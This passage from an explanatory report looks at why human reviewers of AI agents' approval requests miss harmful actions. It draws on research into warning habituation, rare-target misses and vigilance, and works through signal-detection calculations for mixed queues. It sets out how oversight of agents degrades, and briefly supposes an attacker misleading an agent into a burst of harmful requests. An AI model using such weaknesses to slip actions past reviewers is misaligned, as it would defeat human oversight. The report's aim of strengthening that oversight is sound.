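The decline was too gradual for a student to notice from one warning to the next. In the researchers' model, each warning with the fixed design reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by just under 3%. The average student saw about 71 warnings, enough to reduce the odds to about a seventh of their starting value. With the changing designs, each warning reduced the odds by just over 1%.

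The same article reports a laboratory experiment on whether a night's rest restores attention. For five days in a row, 15 people viewed 260 images a day in a brain scanner, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times. An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. The average number of fixations per image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

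People recovered some of this attention overnight, but they started each day less attentive than the day before. They regained about 0.37 fixations per warning, roughly half of the 0.76 they lost over a day's four showings, as estimated from the model. The students in the app store experiment also rejected more risky apps after a break of a day or more, though that result is significant only on a one-tailed test. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed habituation in both experiments but didn't improve recovery.

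### How much of this applies to AI approvals?

In the browser experiment, as in the shop owner's queue, routine items preceded one that mattered. But the experiment's notices came within a few minutes of each other, faster than most software produces them. Vance and colleagues ask whether the same number of notices spread over a longer period would have the same effect. The app store results show that habituation can build up over weeks at a slow pace, but they concern repeated warnings, not notices.

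More importantly, every notice in the browser experiment required a click. A line such as "Backup finished" in an approval queue usually doesn't, so it gives reviewers no practice at clicking without reading. If part of the carry-over comes from the habit of clicking, notices that need no click should do less harm than the experiment suggests. Notices that reviewers must dismiss before they can continue are more like the ones in the experiment.

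Harmless decision requests may resemble harmful ones even more closely than notices do, because they appear in the same kind of box and the reviewer answers them with the same button. The app store experiment contained no notices, yet the miss rate more than tripled among students who kept seeing one design. Separating notices from decision requests would leave this source of habituation in place. Designers also can't give harmful requests a distinct appearance unless the software can already recognise them.

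The warnings in these experiments also needed little analysis, since a student only had to compare a short list of permissions with four forbidden ones. The shop owner, by contrast, would have to check the supplier's new account number against an independent record. Habituation may keep a reviewer from looking at the payment, but even a careful look at the prompt might not expose the forgery. A more noticeable design can only prevent misses caused by inattention.

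The 21-point rise in click-through for the location request can't serve as an estimate for AI approvals, because about 75% of people refused that request when it came first, leaving plenty of room for refusals to fall. Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands, even early in a session, that a 21-point fall would have been impossible. Also, giving a website access to one's location is not always a mistake, unlike approving a harmful action.

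The reviewer's goal may matter too. The warning interrupted people who were racing to classify pictures, and it had nothing to do with their task. A programmer who wants an agent to get on with its work is in a similar position. Someone who opens a queue to check payments may give each request more attention, but none of these experiments tested that.

It is also unclear how the harm grows with the number of notices. The browser experiment compared none with 14, so it can't show whether three would have been harmless or 50 much worse. CPS-VO's *The Blurring of Non-essential Notifications and Critical Security Warnings*, a description of the team's research project, lists the volume of notices among the conditions to study, along with carry-over between devices, such as from a phone to a desktop computer. If habituation crosses devices, moving routine notices from the approval queue to the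 reviewer's phone would help less than removing them altogether.

Adding notices made the warning rarer as well as more familiar, since it was now one message in 15 instead of the only one. People might have clicked through it more often partly because they no longer expected anything important. But the two dissimilar messages were just as rare at that point, and people didn't click through them more often. Unless there were too few clicks to reveal an effect, rarity alone can't explain why people clicked through the location request.

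## How much more often are rare targets missed than common ones?

People are roughly two to four times as likely to miss a target when it is rare as when it is common, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

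Experiments like this can isolate the effect of rarity, which the browser experiment could not. Researchers can show the same targets among more or fewer pictures without targets, and keep everything else the same.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Each set had 20 threats, among either 40 bags or 1,000. The volunteers missed about 20% of the threats (roughly four) in the small set and about 40% (roughly eight) in the large one. The threats were the same, so adding 960 harmless bags roughly doubled the number missed. Harmless items in an approval queue might have a similar effect, although the volunteers had to give an answer for every bag and reviewers don't have to respond to notices.

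The effect also occurs when people aren't looking for a familiar object. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashboard video clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, meaning anything that called for an immediate response. Sixteen drivers missed 18% of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and the same drivers missed 40% when only 4% did.

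In a later experiment, 32 other drivers missed 37% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 57% at 1% prevalence. The researchers had told half of them about the low-prevalence effect and urged them to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference. The 57% is approximate because each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session.

### Frequent targets don't protect rare ones

A reviewer who finds something to refuse every few minutes may still miss rarer problems more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this with a search in which half of the pictures contained a target, but some kinds of target were much rarer than others. Volunteers missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the very rare ones. Targets were so frequent overall that the volunteers can't have missed the rarest ones because they had stopped expecting to find anything.

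Later work supports this result. When people search for several targets at once, they detect the more common ones more often, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Researchers have also tried adding frequent targets to help people notice more of the rare ones, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this among several failed attempts from 2007.

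The largest body of data comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that Duke University researchers analysed searches of 20 million virtual suitcases. Half of the suitcases contained a forbidden item, of which there were 78 kinds. When a kind of item appeared in more than 1% of suitcases, players found it 92% of the time. They found the 30 "ultra-rare" kinds, which each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of suitcases, only 27% of the time.

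Mitroff and Biggs report in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by about the same amount each time an item became ten times rarer. Frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in detection between kinds of item.

That close fit doesn't prove that rarity caused all of the misses. The data come from a commercial game in which players had less practice at recognising the rare items, which may also have been harder to see. In the luggage experiment, which used the same threats in both conditions, rarity only doubled the miss rate.

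Both results still matter for approval queues because harmful actions come in many kinds. Mitroff makes a similar point about mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. About one in 100 or 200 shows cancer, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The shop owner may reject a badly worded reply to a customer every morning but see a forged invoice only once in several years. If people track each kind of target separately, rejecting the replies will do little to keep the owner alert to the invoice.

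### Do professionals miss rare targets too?

Laboratory volunteers have little training and little at stake, so professionals might do better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a Boston hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Each added image went to one radiologist, and nobody reported recognising a planted case. The additions only raised the share of images showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%.

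Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a research session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers on average, while the radiologists doing their normal work had missed 30% (15 of 50). Those 15 cancers were detectable, since all six readers in the research session found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

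The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated at work, where they believed the patients were real. That is a reason to doubt that they were careless there, but they may also have flagged images more readily in the research session because a false alarm would not worry a patient. They flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% at work, a difference that could be due to chance.

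These rates give a criterion (c) of about 0.2 at work and −0.3 in the session. They give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the session, but 50 cancers are too few to show whether that difference is real.

In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), Wolfe suggests that the rarity of cancer may cause perhaps half of the misses in breast cancer screening. This is a guess from a single study with deliberately chosen cases, some of which another radiologist had already missed. Wolfe also reports similar effects in cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and in newly trained airport screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe and three others, 2013), so training evidently doesn't remove the effect.

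### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

In most of these experiments, people became less willing to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from other things. For example, when hazards became rare, the drivers' false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4% while their miss rate rose. Their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, but their d′ did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a prevalence of about 50% and one between 1% and 30%, usually between 2% and 5%. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

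The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. But the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, since their model predicts that future studies will find a shift in the same direction.

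When targets are rare, a stricter criterion is reasonable if all errors are equally bad. Suppose that 1,000 clips contain 40 hazards. Drivers who judged them as they did when hazards were rare would miss about 16 and raise 13 false alarms. With the criterion they used when hazards were common, they would miss only about seven but raise 83 false alarms. The stricter criterion therefore avoids about 70 false alarms but adds nine misses, which is a worse result if a miss can kill someone. Signal detection theory has a formula for the best criterion, based on how common targets are and how bad each kind of error is.

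Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) propose that prevalence changes both the criterion and a quitting threshold, which determines how long a person keeps looking before deciding that there is no target. Schneier (2010) reproduces their abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

Their two experiments used simulated luggage. In one, 98% of the bags contained a target. People then made more false alarms, as a change of criterion would predict, and took much longer to decide that a bag had no target. But they answered "present" no faster, so the errors did not come simply from answering too fast. In the other, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 bags. The criterion and the time people took to decide that a bag had no target followed it up and down, while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

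People look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. This fits the idea that they stop searching early. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that idea for searches of moving displays, so it may not hold everywhere.

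The two changes are easy to confuse in the results. Someone who looks at fewer objects will find fewer targets, but will also mistake fewer harmless objects for targets. Both rates also fall when the criterion rises, so a steady d′ doesn't prove that people examined everything as carefully as before.

In an approval queue, the shop owner might notice the supplier's new account number and decide it is probably fine, or might approve the payment before reading that far. Lowering the criterion would help only if the owner had read the number.

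### Are the misses just slips?

In laboratory searches, a person who has pressed the "absent" key 50 times in a row may press it again before realising that a target is there, so some misses may have little to do with perception or judgement. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested this with 20 volunteers who searched for tools among other objects. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

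| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before correction | Missed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, both groups missed rare targets more often than common ones. The second group, which could correct its answers, then caught well over half of its misses at the lowest prevalence, and 94% of all corrections turned a miss into a hit. People who could not correct their answers still slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare target, even though nobody told them they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the target but answered too quickly, and that prevalence has no effect once they can correct these mistakes.

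The first conclusion is better supported than the second. After corrections, people still missed 10% of the rare targets and 4% of the common ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

In later experiments, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct their answers. Kosovicheva and colleagues asked another 16 drivers after every clip whether they wanted to change their answer. These drivers still missed 34% of hazards when hazards were rare and 18% when they were common. In a study whose abstract appears on Altmetric, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. They also missed more mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. The increase persisted when people could correct their answers, when they had to say how certain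 they were, and when they could look at the faces again.

Fleck and Mitroff expected the effect to matter less in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of less than three. They cited a laboratory study in which prevalence had not changed radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues later found more misses in the clinic when targets were rare. They also noted that a reanalysis of the laboratory study had found a change in radiologists' confidence ratings consistent with a shift in criterion.

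In an experiment that Fleck and Mitroff discuss, volunteers received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. The penalties slowed them down, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent", or that people may have waited before starting to search.

Slips probably account for more of the misses in fast approval queues than in slow ones. A programmer who clears a permission prompt every ten seconds is working at close to laboratory speed, and may recognise a dangerous command just after clicking, which is too late if the command runs immediately. Someone who takes a minute to check a payment is less likely to make this kind of mistake.

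### When people see more of what is disappearing

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge the colour of patches that ranged from blue to purple. When blue patches became rare, people started calling some ambiguous patches blue. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change, because people's idea of what counts as blue expands as blue becomes rarer. People were also more likely to judge written requests unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare.

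In an approval queue, this would mean that reviewers refuse more harmless requests as harmful ones become rarer. They would need less evidence to judge a request harmful, rather than more, and would miss a smaller share of the harmful requests that remained.

Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. Lyu and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Caruso and colleagues, found that people judging ambiguous items widened the rare category when nobody told them whether they were right. When they learned the right answer each time, they became more reluctant to put items in that category. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "purple" may begin to suspect that some of the patches were blue. Feedback removes that doubt by repeatedly confirming that "purple" was correct.

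*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference presentation, reports a similar contrast in visual search. Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rarer, and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who received no feedback had no reliable increase in misses, but they made more false alarms when Ts were rarer. Most harmful actions are far rarer than 20%, and the experiment can't show what happens at 1%.

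Kosovicheva and colleagues tested a prevalence of 4% with three groups of drivers, who received different amounts of feedback.

| Feedback | Missed when 50% of clips had a hazard | Missed when 4% did | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18% | 40% | +0.75 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16% | 26% | +0.40 |
| None | 24% | 27% | +0.13 (not significant) |

Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect almost disappeared, but the drivers did not broaden what they counted as a hazard. Caruso and colleagues describe the same result among both novices and experts searching for cancerous blood cells.

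Their combined analysis gives less reason to think that the effect disappears without feedback. Feedback after every answer increased the shift in criterion by about 0.97 standard deviations. The average shift across all the studies was 1.8, so the studies without such feedback must still have averaged a sizeable shift of roughly 0.8 or more.

### Which effect should an approval queue produce?

Approval queues rarely tell reviewers whether an answer was right, so the fourfold increase in misses in the 2005 experiment is probably larger than the increase in these queues, and the road experiment without feedback might seem the better guide.

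But reviewers do learn something from the consequences of their answers. They soon find out if they refused a harmless action, because the work stops, whereas the damage from approving a harmful one may stay hidden for weeks while the agent keeps working. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers face a similar imbalance. Drivers notice when they brake for nothing, and many such experiences may make them slower to react to a real hazard.

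This is nearly the opposite of the situation in the group that heard only about missed hazards. No experiment described here gave people feedback mainly on their false alarms, but such feedback would probably raise their criterion, since each correction would be for being too cautious.

Even without feedback, people may also know that targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, but their software announced before each set of pictures whether targets would be frequent or rare, and misses still tripled when targets were rare. Advance knowledge was not enough to produce this effect in the road experiment, where the drivers also knew that hazards would be relatively rare. The results may differ because the errors were of different kinds. If most of the extra misses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment were slips, they came from the habit of pressing one key, which can form without feedback.

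Real reviewers show little sign of broadening what they count as harmful. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission prompts, and the GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience. Neither finding is conclusive, because most prompts may be harmless and the code may have improved. The most likely outcome in an approval queue is still that misses rise, but by less than in laboratory studies with constant feedback.

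### From pictures to written requests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching images, where the target is usually hard to find but unmistakable once the person looks at it. A payment request fits on one line, so the shop owner can hardly overlook it. The owner has to decide whether it is safe.

Judging whether two faces match is closer to reviewing a written request, because both faces are in view and there is nothing to search for. People also miss rare targets more often in face matching, which suggests that the effect could extend to written requests. However, Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching study that found the effect only when people received feedback. The clearest cases of concept change also come from tasks in which people classify one item at a time. Feedback on past answers may therefore matter more for reviewing written requests than for searching luggage.

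Approval queues also differ from radiology in how much the reviewer can see. A radiologist who stops too soon leaves part of an image unexamined, but the whole image was available. An approval prompt may leave out the deciding facts, as the short descriptions did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Reviewers can then miss a problem even if they read every word, and such misses would occur at any prevalence. But rarity may discourage reviewers from opening the details when a product offers them.

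It is also uncertain whether notices make harmful actions seem rarer. In nearly all of these experiments, people had to respond to every image, including those without a target. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* argues that people may rely less on prevalence when they wait for a target instead of deciding about each item. A notice such as "Backup finished" requires no decision, so reviewers may not count it when they estimate how often requests are harmful.

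Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches. In one, a target appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of the displays, while in the other it always appeared in half. The prevalence in the first search affected performance in the second only when the two used similar-looking items. Likewise, notices that look like decision requests might make reviewers more reluctant to refuse those requests, and giving notices a distinct appearance might prevent this.

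Mixing tasks is not necessarily harmful. Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing it up*, compared searches that people did in separate blocks with searches that changed from one display to the next, and found similar results. But every display in this study and in the one by Son and colleagues required a search and an answer, so neither can show how people treat items that need no answer.

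## What does signal detection theory predict when notices are added to a queue of decisions?

Signal detection theory predicts that adding notices will make a reviewer miss more harmful actions if the reviewer treats notices and decision requests as the same kind of item. A reviewer who keeps them separate should miss no more than before. The theory also predicts the size of the increase, because it includes a formula for the best criterion.

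### The best criterion

A reviewer should refuse a request when the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the severity of a miss, is greater than the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the severity of a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 51 (about 2%) chance of being harmful.

That chance depends on the prevalence, p, and on the reviewer's impression of the request. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a harmful request would give that impression than a harmless one. Multiplying it by p / (1 − p) gives the odds that the request is harmful. The reviewer should therefore refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds

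β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a fuller version that adds the benefit of a correct approval to the cost of a false alarm and the benefit of a correct refusal to the cost of a miss.

The criterion, c, follows from β. If both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an impression at distance x from the midpoint between them has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

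c = ln β / d′.

### Twenty requests and 180 notices

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 receives 20 decision requests, two of them harmful, and a miss does 50 times as much damage as a false alarm. Prevalence is 10%, so β is 9/50, or 0.18, and the best criterion is −0.86. The reviewer then misses about 3% of harmful actions and refuses 44% of harmless ones, or about eight. Those eight refusals together do far less damage than one miss.

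Suppose the agent now adds 180 notices, and the reviewer treats all 200 items alike. Prevalence falls to 1%, β rises to 1.98 and the best criterion becomes 0.34. The reviewer misses about 26% of harmful actions and refuses only 9% of harmless requests, although d′ is still 2.

For example, a request whose impression falls exactly at the midpoint gives no evidence either way, so its chance of being harmful equals the prevalence. In the short queue that chance is 10%, which is above the 2% limit, so the reviewer refuses the request. In the long queue it is 1%, so the reviewer approves the same request.

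The new criterion is reasonable for a reviewer who can't tell notices from requests, since keeping the old one would mean flagging about 80 notices. But it gives worse results on the 20 requests. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50, the expected loss on those requests rises from about 11 to 27.

Notices do more damage when harmful requests are hard to recognise, because the reviewer then has to rely more on expectations.

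| d′ | Missed, requests alone | Missed, with notices | False alarms, requests alone | False alarms, with notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 57% | 89% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 26% | 44% | 9% |
| 3 | 2% | 10% | 18% | 4% |

### When mixing should do no harm

These increases occur only if the reviewer counts notices among the items that could be harmful. A reviewer who can tell notices from decision requests without effort should use the prevalence of harmful items within each kind. Two of the 20 requests are harmful however many backups the agent reports, so the best criterion stays at −0.86 and the miss rate at 3%. Mixing could still worsen this reviewer's performance through habituation, fatigue or lack of time, but not by changing how often they expect a request to be harmful.

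Separating notices from decisions imperfectly would undo only some of the damage from mixing them. With a d′ of 2, the miss rate would be about 7% if one notice in ten affected the reviewer's sense of how common harm is, and about 17% if half of them did.

### How closely do people follow the formula?

People usually move their criterion in the predicted direction, but not as far as the formula implies. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) had 15 people look for guns and knives in simulated luggage. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 94% to 6%, their criterion rose by 0.9, from −0.3 to 0.6, while d′ stayed at 3.6. The formula predicts a rise of about 1.5. The relative seriousness of misses and false alarms doesn't affect this prediction if it stays the same, because it cancels out when one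 criterion is subtracted from the other.

The same calculation gives similar results for two other experiments.

| Experiment | Change in prevalence | Predicted rise in criterion | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues, luggage | 94% to 6% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues, road hazards with full feedback | 50% to 4% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* | 50% to 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

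In each case, people shifted their criterion by a little under 60% of the predicted amount. If the reviewer in the worked example did the same, adding 180 notices would raise the miss rate from 3% to about 13% instead of the predicted 26%. Drivers who received no feedback raised their criterion by only 0.13, and the same shift would raise the reviewer's miss rate to about 4%.

The effect of making harmful actions extremely rare is less clear. The formula depends on the logarithm of the odds, so a fall in prevalence from 5% to 1% should move the criterion more than half as far as a fall from 50% to 5%. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relationship with prevalence itself, which would make the fall from 5% to 1% matter very little. However, most of the conditions they analysed lay between 2% and 5%, so their data can't show which relationship is right. In the Airport Scanner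 game, detection followed the logarithm of frequency.

People also seem to learn prevalence slowly. Ishibashi and colleagues found that the last ten bags had little effect on how long people searched. They cite an earlier estimate that people judge prevalence over about 48 items. In the 200-item queue, 48 consecutive items would contain about five decision requests and 43 notices. If notices affect a reviewer's estimate of prevalence at all, one morning's notices could be enough to change what the reviewer expects.

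### Can people hold two expectations at once?

One way to find out is probability cueing, in which a signal before each display shows people how likely a target is. A label in a queue could similarly show a reviewer whether the next item might be harmful.

Ishibashi and colleagues tried this in a second luggage experiment with 15 other people. In one part, 20% of the bags contained a weapon. A plus sign or an asterisk appeared before each bag. One symbol meant a 50% chance of a weapon and the other meant 6%. People learned what the symbols meant, estimating the chances at 46% and 13%. When the symbol meant 50%, they also searched longer before deciding that a bag was safe.

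But their miss rates did not differ reliably between the two symbols. Their false alarm rate was slightly higher after the 50% symbol (2.4%) than after the 6% symbol (1%). Each person saw only about 12 weapons after the 6% symbol, so a small effect on misses could have gone undetected. Still, Ishibashi and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Lau and Huang, which used coloured backgrounds as cues. Misses followed the overall prevalence even when the colours were always accurate.

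A later experiment had a more hopeful result. Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches*, found that cues changed people's miss rates and decision criterion as well as their search times. They conclude that overall prevalence and the cue both matter. People can therefore adjust to a cue from one display to the next, but not reliably.

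People may form expectations better from direct experience than from a symbol. In *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation to the emergence*, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) had 16 people search for a letter T in displays that strictly alternated between a 95% and a 5% chance of a target. People were less likely to answer "present" on the low-chance displays, which shows that they had formed separate expectations. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the rare targets just as quickly but more often failed to recognise them.

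This difference in recognition was about twice as large when the rare and common targets had different colours. Godwin and colleagues' explanation is that, with two colours, people rarely saw the rare target, so they benefited less from repeatedly finding it. Another possibility is that colour helped people keep the displays apart. The displays also alternated strictly, which made each one's prevalence easy to predict. Predicting it would be harder in a real queue, where the order is irregular.

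Appearance mattered more clearly when people switched unpredictably between two searches, as in the experiment by Son and colleagues. *Transferability of target prevalence effect across two dissociable-prevalence visual search tasks* (Park, Son and Hyun, 2016) used the same design, with one search always on the left of the screen, the other always on the right, and an arrow showing which came next. When both sides used the same letters, students missed more targets on the side where half of the displays contained one if targets were rare on the other side, despite the fixed locations and the arrow.

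Park and colleagues argue that the students still kept the two searches partly separate, citing the different rates at which they answered "present" on the two sides. But those rates would differ even if students used a single criterion for both sides, since one side had more targets. Search times are better evidence. Students with rare targets on one side gave up faster there than on the other, although the researchers concede that this could be a statistical artefact. The changes in error rates did not differ reliably between the two sides.

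Park and colleagues found no carry-over when the two searches used different-looking items, but the 50% search was then so easy that there were few errors for carry-over to change. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Failure of Transferring Target-Prevalence Effect Driven by Visual Dissimilarity of Search Items*, avoided this problem by using two searches of similar difficulty. All 42 students looked for a ring with a gap on a particular side, but the rings were black and round in one search and white and square in the other. The researchers again found no reliable carry-over, even though the gap that defined the target was the same. A small effect is still possible, because each group had 14 students and the result for the criterion was borderline (p = 0.07).

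Reviewers may find it easier to separate notices from requests than these volunteers did to separate two searches. The volunteers had to remember that one kind of display was less likely to contain a target, whereas a notice requires no approval. But the experiments suggest that a small text label may not be enough, because people can know what a cue means without applying it to their decisions.

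### Telling a changed criterion from lost sensitivity

A miss rate of 26% doesn't prove that notices have changed the reviewer's criterion, because a tired reviewer might miss just as many harmful actions while still refusing 44% of harmless ones. In that case, d′ would have fallen from 2 to about 0.8. The tired reviewer needs rest, or perhaps clearer information, while a reviewer whose criterion has changed needs different expectations or a stronger reason to avoid misses.

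Experiments support the second kind of remedy. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), researchers told participants they had missed more targets than they really had. Participants then found more targets but also raised more false alarms, as expected with a lower criterion. Changing the pay-offs can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weakened the low-prevalence effect.

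Ordinary logs can't show whether a reviewer's criterion has risen or their sensitivity has fallen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays constant, whether they take no longer over complex actions than over simple ones, and whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. These signs could reveal a change, but a fall in disagreement could result from either problem or from a better agent.

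A company would need requests known to be harmful or harmless, with some of each, to distinguish a changed criterion from lost sensitivity. It could show them to the same reviewers in queues with and without notices, in random order. If misses rise and false alarms fall enough to keep d′ steady, the criterion has probably changed. If misses rise while false alarms stay the same or increase, sensitivity has fallen. The company should also record whether reviewers open the details of each request, because skipping the details can reduce both hits and false alarms.

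A small change in the false alarm rate can determine whether a rise in misses reflects lower sensitivity. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10% prevalence, while false alarms fell from about 2% to 0.4%. Those averages give a d′ of about 2.3 and 2.4, so sensitivity hardly changed. If false alarms had stayed at 2%, d′ would have fallen to 1.8 with the same misses.

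Detecting a difference of 1.6 percentage points takes many hundreds of harmless requests, which a busy queue supplies quickly. Collecting enough harmful requests is harder, because at 1% prevalence a reviewer would have to go through 5,000 items to see 50. Planting more would make them less rare, which would change the behaviour under study.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The calculations assume that reviewers' impressions of harmful requests vary as much as their impressions of harmless ones. Harmful actions come in many kinds, from forged invoices to deleted files, so impressions of them may vary more. If they varied one and a half times as much, and a reviewer went from refusing 44% of harmless requests to refusing 9%, d′ calculated with the usual formula would rise from about 1.4 to 1.8, even though the reviewer had become no better at recognising harm. Such a rise could hide a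 real loss of sensitivity.

The formula also requires knowing how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm, and the ratio of 50 to 1 is only an illustration. If a miss were 500 times as harmful, adding the notices would raise the miss rate from about 0.1% to 3.5%. The reviewer would also refuse 84% of harmless requests before the notices were added and 42% afterwards, which few businesses would tolerate. This ratio also differs between requests, so the shop owner should need less evidence to refuse a €480 payment than to refuse a reply to a customer.

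An observer can't tell whether a reviewer's criterion is too high without knowing how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as assumed earlier, their criterion was about 1.5. That would be the best criterion for someone who believed that one prompt in 1,000 was dangerous and that a miss was about 300 times as bad as a false alarm, even though it looks reckless.

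Finally, the worked example treats every item as independent, but an agent's actions are often steps in the same task. If an attacker has misled the agent, several harmful requests may arrive close together. A reviewer who finds one should then expect more and lower the criterion for later requests from that task, regardless of how common harmful requests are in the queue overall.

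## Does detection fall simply because people have been watching for a long time?

The worked example with 180 notices assumed that the reviewer was as alert at the last item as at the first. People who watch continuously for rare signals usually get worse at detecting them over time, a decline called the vigilance decrement, and most of it comes in the first half hour or so. The effect is probably weaker in an approval queue, where a request waits until somebody answers it.

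### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more signals as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on research relevant to tank crews.

In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in small steps, about one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, or about once in every 150 steps, the pointer took a double step, which they had to report. Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly.

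Later experiments produced similar curves. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from different laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. The hit rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. The decline also occurs when targets are not very rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a 2025 conference study, 56 people watched for images that stayed on screen slightly too long, and their detection fell whether targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images.

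Mackworth also found ways to reduce or prevent the decline. A telephone call or a half-hour break worked, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Do people notice less or report less?

Early studies that used signal detection theory mostly attributed the decline in detection to a rising criterion. In a 1969 study, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall with time, while d′ stayed the same. The criterion rose more when targets were rarer.

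See and colleagues (1995) reached a different conclusion in a meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 conditions they analysed, with an average effect size of 0.73. This effect size is measured relative to the statistical noise in each study, so it can't be converted into a number of missed targets.

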